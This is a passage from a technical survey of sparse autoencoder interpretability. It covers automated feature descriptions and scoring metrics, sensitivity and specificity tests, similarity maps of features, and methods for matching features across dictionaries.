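Training finds a direction for each feature but doesn't label it, and nobody can read through examples for millions of features. Researchers therefore use automated interpretability, in which a language model writes a description of each feature and the same model or another one tests the description. A feature that seems to represent bridges lacks specificity if it activates on text unrelated to bridges, and lacks sensitivity if it doesn't activate on text that mentions them.

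### From examples to a description

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the research group EleutherAI present an open-source pipeline for this. One of the features they describe, from layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, fires on the word "buffer". The pipeline handles each feature in four steps:

1. It runs 10 million tokens of text through the model and the SAE, and records where the feature fires.
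2. It selects 40 of these dataset examples, each 32 tokens long. They can be the strongest ones, a random sample, or a sample from each tenth of the activation range.
3. Llama 3.1 70B receives the examples, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed, and writes a short description.
4. A scorer model receives the description and 200 passages. The feature fires on half of them, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and the scorer has to say which.

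The examples chosen in the second step affect how accurate the description is. Given the strongest examples, Llama described the buffer feature as a concept of separating, shielding or protecting. Given examples from the whole range, it added "buff" and the television character Buffy, which also activate the feature. The narrow description was 74% accurate at identifying the right passages, and the broad one was 93% accurate. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples produced the better description, which was 89% accurate. The wider sample produced a vague remark about prepositions and articles that was barely better than chance.

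Descriptions based on top examples tend to make a feature look clearer than it is. Across more than 500 features, these descriptions were only slightly less accurate, with a median accuracy of 72% compared with 74% for the other two sampling methods. Most of the difference was on weak activations, so a test that uses only strong examples would miss it.

Many public labels still come from top examples. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up features of a Gemma 3 model on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries. Its selection rule had linked these features to summary quality, but their labels were mostly unrelated to judging text, and some were about numbers or code. A small model wrote them all from top examples. It is unclear from the labels alone whether they are wrong or the features track summary quality only by coincidence.

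### Four chosen features and 100 random ones

Templeton and colleagues first tested specificity on four hand-picked features of Claude 3 Sonnet, which they chose because their meaning seemed straightforward. Two came from the largest dictionary and respond to the Golden Gate Bridge and to brain sciences. The other two, from the smallest, respond to popular tourist attractions and to transit infrastructure. For each feature, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations from the SAE's training data on this scale:

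| Rating | How the description relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | vaguely related, or related only to text further away |
| 2 | loosely related to the marked text, or related to the text next to it |
| 3 | cleanly identifies the marked text |

Opus rated the strongest activations as highly consistent with the descriptions, but its ratings fell as activations weakened. The bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to use for which parts.

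Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why features are less specific when they activate weakly. Sonnet may use the strength of a feature to represent confidence, or to separate central examples from related ones. Interference between overlapping directions, flaws in the SAE or slightly wrong descriptions could also be responsible. The drop in specificity did not worry them much, because strong activations affect the model's behaviour most. They had also seen that setting weak activations to zero, roughly as JumpReLU's thresholds do, could improve specificity without much harm to the reconstruction.

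Four chosen features can show that interpretable features exist but not how common they are, so the researchers examined random samples of features and compared them with Sonnet's neurons. They first checked whether the SAE's features simply duplicated individual neurons. For a random subset of features in the smallest dictionary, they calculated each feature's correlation with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3, so no single neuron accounted for more than 9% of the variance in the feature's activation.

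The researchers then took 100 random features and 100 random neurons. Opus wrote a description of each and used it to predict activations on text it had not seen. On average, the predictions were significantly better for features. Random features also scored higher than neurons from the preceding layer on the 0-to-3 scale. The researchers also looked through 50 of each and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated things. This is good evidence that an SAE improves on neurons, but neurons are a weak baseline, since their mixed meanings were the reason for training SAEs.

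### Scoring millions of descriptions

The test on 100 features used simulation, a method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023. The scorer uses a feature's description to predict its activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Simulation takes too much compute to run on millions of features, so Paulo and colleagues developed methods that need less compute and only test whether a description distinguishes text that activates the feature from text that doesn't.

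| Method | What the scorer does | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicts the activation of every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | says whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | says whether the marked tokens fit the description | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | measures how similar the description and the passage are as vectors | about $50 | 0.32 |
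| Surprisal | measures whether the description makes the passage easier to predict | – | 0.34 |

The costs for the first three assume 100 passages per feature and Llama 70B as the scorer. The human ratings cover only 81 descriptions. At these prices, scoring the 11.7 million alive features of the largest Sonnet dictionary would cost about $69,000 with detection and about $26 million with the most expensive form of simulation, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer.

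Writing the descriptions costs less than scoring them. Paulo and colleagues estimate the cost of writing them at $200 per million features. This seems low, because the examples alone total 1.28 billion tokens, which would cost about $440 at the per-token price implied by their scoring costs.

The methods can give the same description very different scores. Llama's description of one feature, as URLs with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Recognising a marked link was easy, but the description did not indicate which part of the link would activate the feature. Another description, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It fitted the marked verbs but was too vague to pick out the right passages.

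Median scores for features were well above those for neurons, even when Paulo and colleagues made the neurons sparser by counting only the 32 most active ones on each token:

| What the pipeline described | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
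| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| An SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Better-written descriptions would probably not raise these scores much. Descriptions that people wrote for 100 features scored 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, about the same as Llama's.

Some features have low scores because the text that activates them has little in common, even though their effects on the model's output are consistent. One Gemma feature makes the model produce words about reputation, but no simple description fits the text that activates it. For such features, Paulo and colleagues added intervention scoring, which tests whether a description fits the change in the model's output when the feature is strengthened.

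### Why sensitivity is harder to measure

Researchers can test a feature's specificity by collecting text on which it fires. Testing sensitivity is harder because they need text that contains the concept whether or not the feature fires, which requires a precise idea of the concept. Templeton and colleagues had no unbiased way of producing such text. They also point out that a feature may represent something narrower than its description, in which case it should not fire on everything that fits the description. They made one basic check, confirming that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

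Detection is a poor test of sensitivity because the passages that do not activate the feature, which make up half the test, are chosen at random and rarely contain the concept. Suppose one passage in 1,000 mentions a bridge and a bridge feature fires on only half of those. About one in 2,000 of the passages where it does not fire will then mention a bridge. A sample of 100 such passages has a 95% chance of containing no mention of a bridge, in which case the feature will score as well as one that fires on every mention.

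In August 2024, Anthropic described a harder test, prompted by cases such as a "flower" feature that fires on a description of one flower but not on a description of another. Claude writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves a given concept, such as sarcasm or photosynthesis. The researchers pick a feature that fires on just one of the sentences, and Claude has to use the feature's dataset examples to work out which one. A wrong answer could mean that the feature is erratic or that its examples are misleading.

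Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity without using descriptions of the features. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 examples that activate a feature and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. In a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

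Poor imitation in the new texts explains little of this result. In a blind test, people rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. However, Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled, because the rest fired too rarely or did not fire reliably on shortened versions of their own examples. The estimate that about 6% of well-described features have low sensitivity therefore applies to the more common and simpler features.

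Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, in all seven kinds of SAE that they compared. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, point to a different cause. They measured how often a feature stays active when a text is paraphrased, using TopK dictionaries for GPT-2. Quadrupling the size of the dictionary hardly changed the result for rare features, but quadrupling *k* did:

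| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at *k* = 32, 64 and 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Sensitivity at 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 features | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

With a higher *k*, more features have pre-activations close to the cutoff, where a small change in wording can push them out of the top *k*. When the wording changed, active features nearest the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it. Reconstruction improved as *k* increased, so choosing *k* by reconstruction error alone would favour less reliable features. Training rare features to keep their rank when the text was paraphrased raised their sensitivity by 8.8 percentage points.

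The two studies agree that sparser dictionaries have more sensitive features. They may disagree about the effect of dictionary size because the largest dictionary of Huang and colleagues was smaller than any in the Gemma suite that Tian and colleagues tested. Their "rare" features fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, far more often than a typical Sonnet feature. Some low sensitivity scores may be harmless, since a feature for a particular phrase should not fire when a paraphrase removes that phrase.

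### High scores from untrained models

Even an accurate description does not show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that the scores differed between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one.

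A control experiment helps explain this. When the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, scores fell to about chance. A random transformer still gives the same word the same embedding each time, and its layers seem to preserve much of that information. An SAE can then learn a feature that fires on one word, and a description naming that word will be correct.

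Heap and colleagues also found that trained and random models differed in the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is low if the feature fires on a single token and high if it fires on many. In trained models this entropy rose with depth, while features of random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The researchers accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but they object to using an average score as evidence of it. This objection applies to Sonnet too, because Templeton and colleagues compared features with neurons but not with features from a randomised Sonnet.

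### How much a score depends on the test

Some scores can be high for reasons unrelated to the description. In fuzzing, Neuronpedia's software marks tokens in both activating and inactive passages, but by different rules. In GPT-2 tests, activating passages had 1.9 marks on average and inactive passages had 3.6. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, wrote a rule that doesn't use the description and only counts marks. Given the number of marks in the inactive passages, the rule was 96.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for language models that had read the descriptions.

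The language models may not have been counting marks, since the average score of a Llama scorer stayed the same when Chen equalised the marks. In a separate simulation test without such cues, one scorer's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.33 when it had the right description and at 0.01 when it had another feature's. The descriptions do contain information, but a fuzzing score of 0.84 is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the descriptions can score 0.97.

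Scores for individual features also vary with choices that should not matter. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 features per model while changing the text collection, the random sample of examples, the model writing the descriptions or the wording. For every metric, these choices together accounted for more of the variation than the type of SAE did. With a new random sample from the same text, the ten features with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as they would by chance.

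Detection was the most stable metric overall, while fuzzing scores changed considerably when only the wording of a description changed. Detection also shows passages without marks, so the counting rule doesn't affect it. These are good reasons to prefer detection, even though fuzzing agreed better with people in the small comparison by Paulo and colleagues.

Automated interpretability scores are much more repeatable when averaged over many features than for single features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran one such test five times on the same Gemma dictionary and got a mean score of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. These scores are therefore better suited to describing a whole dictionary than to picking out its most interpretable features.

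### Reconstruction as a guide to interpretability

Researchers could skip most of these tests if better reconstruction reliably meant better features. Anthropic's August 2024 experiments are weak evidence that it does. Scores on its interpretability tests improved as the training loss fell, but the researchers had chosen those tests partly because the scores tracked the loss, which they already believed to be a sign of quality. Newer types of SAE did better than the original ReLU version, but the differences among them were too small for the tests to detect.

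*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight metrics. How well an SAE balanced sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably predict its performance on other tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a series of nested dictionaries from small to large, reconstructed activations somewhat worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight metrics.

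Larger dictionaries had better reconstruction and higher automated interpretability scores. In most types of SAE, however, they also had more feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one fires in its place. For instance, a feature for mammals might not fire on pigs. Absorption reduces a feature's sensitivity, so it can worsen while descriptions of what does activate each feature become more accurate.

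Two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs did best have since turned out to be unreliable. Both test whether removing some features affects one concept without affecting others. Chanin found that when the tests removed 500 features, scores on both fell as SAEs trained longer. On artificial data with known features, one of them gave lower scores to SAEs that recovered those features better. The case against relying on reconstruction is weaker without these two metrics, but it still has support from absorption, which Chanin did not audit, and from a test of whether researchers can change one fact about a city without changing others.

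Chanin also compared four Matryoshka variants, each trained from three random starts. Only seven of 34 scores differed between variants by clearly more than chance. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and none measured automated interpretability. Reconstruction error is thus the most precise way to tell similar SAEs apart, even though a lower error may not mean better features. It remains a common measure in practice; Chanin and colleagues evaluated their Qwen3 dictionaries by reconstruction and by how well substituting the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions, and added one case study of steering.

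## Arranging features by similarity

Researchers arrange features by similarity so that anyone who finds an interesting feature can look at those near it. Templeton and colleagues found some of Sonnet's features this way. Researchers may also learn something about the model from the arrangement if nearby features turn out to have related meanings.

### From directions to a map

The usual measure is the cosine similarity between two features' decoder vectors:

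$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_a\cdot\mathbf{d}_b}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_a\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a small dictionary has features for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and vaccines, with decoder vectors (2, 0, 0), (4, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The first two have a dot product of 8 and lengths of 2 and 5, so their cosine similarity is 8/10 = 0.8, and Alcatraz is the bridge's nearest neighbour. The vaccine feature has a similarity of 0 to both, so it has no close neighbour, but a search for its nearest neighbour would still return one of them.

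Going from these numbers to a map takes several steps, and each one loses information:

| Step | What it produces | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Scale decoder vectors to length one | a direction for each feature | how often and how strongly the feature fires |
| Compute cosine similarities | one number for each pair | what the two features have in common |
| Find nearest neighbours | a short list for each feature | relations to all other features |
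| Cluster | groups of features | gradual transitions between groups |
| Project to two dimensions | a picture | most of the original distances |

The largest Sonnet dictionary has 11.7 million live features, which form about 68 trillion pairs, so it makes sense to use software that finds approximate neighbours without comparing every pair. Dead features are best left out because they can be near-duplicates of live ones, as happened in Gemma 2 2B.

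The last step usually uses UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points on a plane by pulling linked points together and pushing the rest apart. The user chooses how many neighbours to link and how tightly points may pack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that detect suicidal ideation, applies UMAP to scaled decoder vectors and describes UMAP's role as mainly exploratory and qualitative.

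A flat map cannot preserve all the distances between features. Perpendicular directions of length one are all √2 apart, but at most three points on a plane can be equally far from one another. A dictionary contains thousands of nearly perpendicular directions, so UMAP has to put some unrelated features closer together than others. Clustering the original directions instead of the points on the finished map avoids this problem.

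### Three neighbourhoods in Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues mapped the neighbourhoods of three features, using directions from all three dictionaries. These directions can be compared because the dictionaries describe the same activations, so their directions lie in the same space. Some neighbours are narrower versions of a feature in a smaller dictionary.

The features closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature represent places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and nearby Solano County are further away. Features for tourist destinations elsewhere, including the Isle of Skye in Scotland and the Médoc wine region in France, are further still.

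The neighbourhood of an immunology feature has several distinct clusters. One covers people with weakened immune systems and the diseases that cause this. Features on one side of it progress from specific illnesses, such as colds and flu, to immune responses and then to the organs involved. Features on the other side progress from microscopic parts of the immune system, such as immunoglobulins, to techniques such as vaccines. Features for legal and social immunity form a separate cluster at the edge. They share a word with the rest but little of the meaning, so similar directions may partly reflect vocabulary.

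The third neighbourhood surrounds a feature for inner conflict. It has no clean clusters, but its regions have different themes. Features for balancing trade-offs lie near those for opposing principles and legal conflict. Both groups are some distance from features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt.

Templeton and colleagues conclude that the distance between feature directions roughly matches how related the concepts are. Their evidence is qualitative. They chose the central features, one team member clustered the directions and drew the maps, and another picked the regions of interest. People who can see both the labels and the layout may find themes in almost any group of features. A stricter test would start from randomly chosen features and ask judges who had not seen the map to tell real neighbours from other features.

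### How close counts as near

There is no natural cutoff for calling two features neighbours. In *Llama Scope*, He and colleagues used random directions as a baseline. For *F* random directions in *D* dimensions, the chance that any pair has a cosine similarity above

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{12\ln F}{D}}$$

is only about 2/*F*. For their larger dictionaries, with 131,072 features in 4,096 dimensions, this limit is 0.186. When they generated that many random directions, the most similar pair reached only 0.10.

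They then mapped 36 features close to one about events harmful to humanity. The map included features about wars, pandemics, hurricanes and Brexit, and even its least similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.28. Although He and colleagues warn that cosine similarity does not directly measure meaning, they found that features with high similarity tended to have similar descriptions. Michaud and colleagues also found that features in Gemma 2 2B were much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be.

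This baseline is easy to beat because real feature directions are not spread evenly through the space. Random pairs of features from the same dictionary would be a fairer comparison.

The similarity of each feature to its nearest neighbours is a better guide to whether a map will show structure than the average similarity of all pairs. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied UMAP to decoder vectors from models of single-cell biology and got shapeless clouds of points. The paper attributes this to the directions being nearly perpendicular, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.0007. But in a dictionary of 30,000 features, giving every feature 20 neighbours with a similarity of 0.6 would raise the mean by only 0.0004.

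### Features that fire together

Features can belong together without pointing in similar directions. In the earlier example of a circle, features pointing right, left, up and down together represented a single thing, even though the cosine similarity between right and up is 0 and between right and left is −1.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) compared five similarity measures on features from Llama-3.1-8B. The test used the top three features for each of three concepts (colours, days of the week and temperature) and checked whether each measure sorted the nine features into the right groups. Cosine similarity failed, as did the correlation between activation strengths. The two best measures were the probability that one feature fires when the other does, and a score from the Ising model, a physics model of interacting particles. The Ising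 score estimates the direct influence two features have on each other's chance of firing, after accounting for all the other features. A strongly negative score can also place features in the same group, since features for different parts of a circle may rarely fire together.

The test used only nine features, and all three concepts vary continuously, so cosine similarity is likely to work poorly on them. Bhalla and colleagues also used the Ising scores to search a whole dictionary, where they recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still call the approach unreliable, because many features respond to a mixture of things.

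Counting how often features fire together has its own problem, which is that common features fire alongside nearly everything. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared five measures of co-activation, including the Jaccard similarity and the phi coefficient. Jaccard similarity takes the passages in which either feature fires and gives the share in which both do. The phi coefficient is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

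$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00}-m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

Here *m*₁₁ is the number of passages in which both features fire, *m*₀₀ the number in which neither does, and *m*₁₀ and *m*₀₁ the numbers in which only one does. An invented example with 1,000 passages shows the difference:

| Pair | Each fires in | Both fire in | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
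| Common and unrelated | 900 | 810 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Rare and related | 10 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The common features fire together exactly as often as chance predicts, but Jaccard ranks them above the related pair.

When features are grouped by how often they fire together, the groups also depend on the length of the passage used for counting. Counting over longer passages groups features by topic. If the count covers only single tokens, the groups contain features for different aspects of the same thing. For example, on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", Sonnet's most active features include one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. With either length, features may fire together only because their concepts often appear in the same texts.

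### Similar descriptions and similar effects

Another option is to compare the features' descriptions. A language model turns each description into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors measures how alike their descriptions are. This would probably separate legal immunity from vaccines, but it carries over any mistakes in the descriptions. It can also match different senses of a word. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 2B's features for "fox" and consistently found features for Fox News.

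Features could also be similar in how they affect the model's output. Templeton and colleagues estimated such effects to search for features, though not to map them. They took the gradient **g** of the difference between two possible next tokens' scores with respect to the residual stream, and multiplied its dot product with the feature direction by the feature activation. For directions of length one, the effects of two features per unit of activation can differ by at most

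$$\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_a-\mathbf{d}_b\rVert = \lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert\sqrt{2-2\cos(a,b)}$$

By this linear estimate, nearly identical directions therefore have nearly identical effects, but the effects can differ a lot when the similarity is 0.8. The example's bridge and Alcatraz directions, scaled to length one, are (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). If **g** is (0, 1, 0), the bridge feature has no effect and the Alcatraz feature has an effect of 0.6.

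Effects also depend on the prompt. Features for California and Los Angeles mattered when Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, but not when it had to name his team's biggest rival. A map based on effects would therefore need many prompts. A feature's activation is a poor substitute for its effect. On two prompts the researchers studied closely, activation had a correlation of only 0.12 with the effect of setting the feature to zero, compared with 0.81 for the gradient estimate.

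### Structure at three scales

Li and colleagues went beyond reading labels and measured the geometry of public Gemma 2 2B dictionaries.

At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms like the one that "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" form in word embeddings, but found mostly noise among SAE features. They then found that directions unrelated to meaning were obscuring such patterns in the model's own activations at layer 0. The largest of these directions mainly reflected word length, which distorted the shape formed by Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern because "Switzerland" is much longer than the other words. Removing such directions made the parallelograms much clearer. However, the removal method uses the known relations between words to choose which directions to keep, so it favours tidy groups by design. The result also concerns activations, so it does not show that SAE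 features form parallelograms.

At the middle scale, they asked whether features that fire together also point in similar directions. They used 50,000 documents to record which of 16,000 features in a layer 12 dictionary fired in the same 256-token passages, then grouped the features by co-activation alone. When they made two groups, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. When they made three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for longer texts such as scientific papers. The code and mathematics group appeared with all five co-activation measures.

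These groups matched the geometry in two tests:

- They overlapped with groups based only on cosine similarity. For the phi coefficient, the overlap was 954 standard deviations above what shuffled labels gave.
- A simple classifier could predict a feature's group from its direction. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions.

This is the best evidence that feature geometry reflects what features do, and it held up under both controls. But with thousands of features, even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from chance, so these figures do not show how strong the relationship is. Two or three broad groups are also too coarse to show much about whether a feature's ten nearest neighbours share its meaning. The finding is compatible with cosine similarity failing in Bhalla and colleagues' test, which involved much finer groups.

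Li and colleagues do not explain why the structure forms. It may form because activations from code share a common component, and many code features each include part of it in their directions.

At the largest scale, the directions are spread unevenly through the space. Their variance along successive principal components falls as a power law, and it falls fastest in the middle of the model, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12 compared with about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24. This unevenness gives no information about meaning. The paper also describes the middle layers as the most clustered, but its evidence is unclear because it defines a score that should rise with clustering, then cites a lower score in those layers as support.

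### Tools for large dictionaries

Neuronpedia offers a search over 50 million features and other vectors. Users can search their descriptions by meaning, or enter a text and see which features respond most strongly to it. Search works well for people who already know what they are looking for.

*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) includes an interactive map from Google's PAIR research group for browsing 16,384 Gemma Scope features. The map uses UMAP for the layout and hierarchical clustering for the colours, and a language model labelled the clusters. Hussein and colleagues note that many features concern programming, probably because of the training data. They do not specify whether the positions are based on feature directions, descriptions or something else, so it is unclear what closeness on the map means.

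*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) describes Concept Explorer, a tool that avoids the clutter of showing every feature at once by first displaying a small set of representative features, or landmarks. The tool chooses landmarks by simulating random walks between neighbouring features and keeping the features visited most often. Selecting a landmark reveals the features around it. A landmark with few features around it may indicate a rare concept.

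Marcílio-Jr and Eler tried the tool on 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small open model. Opening one landmark showed 20 features for symbols and markers, including programming tokens and list separators. The map uses only the features' descriptions, and some of these look wrong. The prompt for writing them enclosed each active token in double angle brackets, and several descriptions mention the brackets as if they were part of the original text. One of the groups they highlight contains "placeholder markers" such as empty angle brackets, which may come from the prompt rather than the model. The paper demonstrates the tool with examples but does not test whether it helps people find features faster or more accurately.

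Yan and colleagues' SAE Semantic Explorer takes a narrower approach, retrieving only features whose descriptions have a similarity above 0.5 to at least one concept in a user's list. It displays these features with UMAP and as a ball mapper graph. To build the graph, the tool covers the features with overlapping balls in the original space, draws each ball as a node, and connects two nodes if their balls share a feature. In one case, a node containing features for sugar, honey and bees lay on the boundary between food and animals.

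### How maps mislead, and how to check them

A projection can separate true neighbours and place unrelated features side by side. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, two features for music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP distorted the distance between them. One way to check for this is to count how many of each feature's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity are also among its ten nearest on the map. For a single feature, reading the cosine-similarity list is enough, and Yan and colleagues' tool highlights the three nearest neighbours when a user clicks on a feature.

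Clusters can also depend on the method and its settings. For one set of everyday concepts, UMAP showed two large clusters in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, while the ball mapper graph showed many small ones. Ball mapper also has settings, including the radius of the balls, so this comparison does not show which picture is right. Researchers can repeat the analysis with other random seeds, numbers of neighbours and numbers of clusters, and keep only the groups that reappear. They can also run random directions through the same steps to see how much apparent structure the method itself creates. These checks are especially important when comparing maps of different models, as *Beyond Accuracy* does, because two maps can differ even if the underlying relations are the same.

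Finally, a direction that many features share can make unrelated features look similar. If **u** is the shared direction, with length one, then

$$\cos(a,b) = \cos(a,\mathbf{u})\cos(b,\mathbf{u}) + \text{the part from all other directions}$$

Suppose the example's features, already scaled to length one, gain a fourth dimension, with a component of 2 for the bridge and vaccines and 0 for Alcatraz. This gives (1, 0, 0, 2) for the bridge, (0, 0, 1, 2) for vaccines and (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) for Alcatraz. The similarity between the bridge and vaccines rises from 0 to 4/5 = 0.8, while that between the bridge and Alcatraz falls from 0.8 to 0.8/√5, or about 0.36, so vaccines become the bridge's nearest neighbour. One can test for this effect by removing the shared direction from every feature, scaling the results back to length one, and seeing whether the neighbours change.

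PC1, the dominant direction that massive activations create, could raise the similarity between features, but few features in Delisle and Tan's dictionaries were aligned with it. It adds less than 0.01 to the similarity of any two features that were not. The effect could be larger in dictionaries trained, like Sonnet's, with a penalty on the size of feature activations, because in GPT-2 such a penalty left many more features partly aligned with PC1. Other shared directions, such as the one for word length, can also raise similarity, so it is worth checking several of the largest principal components.

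## Comparing dictionaries of different sizes and from different runs

Templeton and colleagues' maps combined features from all three Sonnet dictionaries. Comparing dictionaries can show what a larger one adds and whether a second training run would find the same features. If features are units that the model itself uses, separate runs should tend to find the same ones.

### Matching features by direction

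The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary. Shuffling them leaves the SAE's output unchanged, so feature 12 in one dictionary has no particular connection to feature 12 in another. Researchers therefore pair each feature with the one in the other dictionary whose direction has the highest cosine similarity to its own. They count the pair as a match if the similarity reaches a threshold, often 0.7.

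A cosine similarity of 0.7 is far above what random directions produce, but it corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Only 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other, so two matched features can still differ a lot. The threshold also varies between studies and between models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2, after looking at how features behaved in each model.

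With this method, several features can match the same counterpart. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, instead used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one-to-one to maximise the average similarity of the pairs. Suppose dictionary A has the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and dictionary B has (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1). Both of A's features are closest to B's first feature, with similarities of 0.96 and 0.94, so both count as matched under nearest-neighbour matching. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A's second feature with (0, 1) instead. Their similarity of 0.6 is below the threshold, so only half of A's features have a match.

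For real dictionaries of equal size, the choice of matching method hardly matters. Paulo and Belrose matched essentially the same share of features with either method. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two methods' sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8%. One-to-one matching is less suitable for dictionaries of different sizes, because if one feature in the smaller dictionary splits into eleven in the larger one, only one of the eleven can be matched to it.

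### Splitting and new concepts

Templeton and colleagues found that, near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, larger dictionaries both split existing features into narrower ones and added new ones. The smallest Sonnet dictionary has one "San Francisco" feature, which becomes two in the middle dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the largest, an example of feature splitting. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in that part of the smallest dictionary, where even the nearest features seem unrelated to earthquakes.

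The number of San Francisco features grew about as fast as the dictionaries did. The dictionaries had 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million alive features, so exactly proportional growth would have turned one San Francisco feature into about three and then twelve. If every feature split this quickly, the larger dictionaries would have no room for new concepts. They did learn some, including rarer elements and cities, but we can't tell from one group of related features how much capacity goes to new concepts and how much to splitting old ones.

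*Llama Scope* has the same limitation. It maps 36 features around harmful historical events, taking the six most similar from each of two 32,000-feature dictionaries and the 24 most similar from one with 128,000. Four of the 36 have the label "COVID-19", which could reflect splitting. But the researchers chose to take four times as many features from a dictionary four times as large, so these counts don't measure how much splitting took place.

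He et al. also found that features in the larger dictionaries fire less often. This is consistent with splitting, but it would happen without splitting too, because with 50 active features per token, the average firing rate has to fall from 0.15% to 0.04% when the dictionary quadruples in size.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, a test that covers whole dictionaries. They insert a feature from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and see whether the reconstruction improves.

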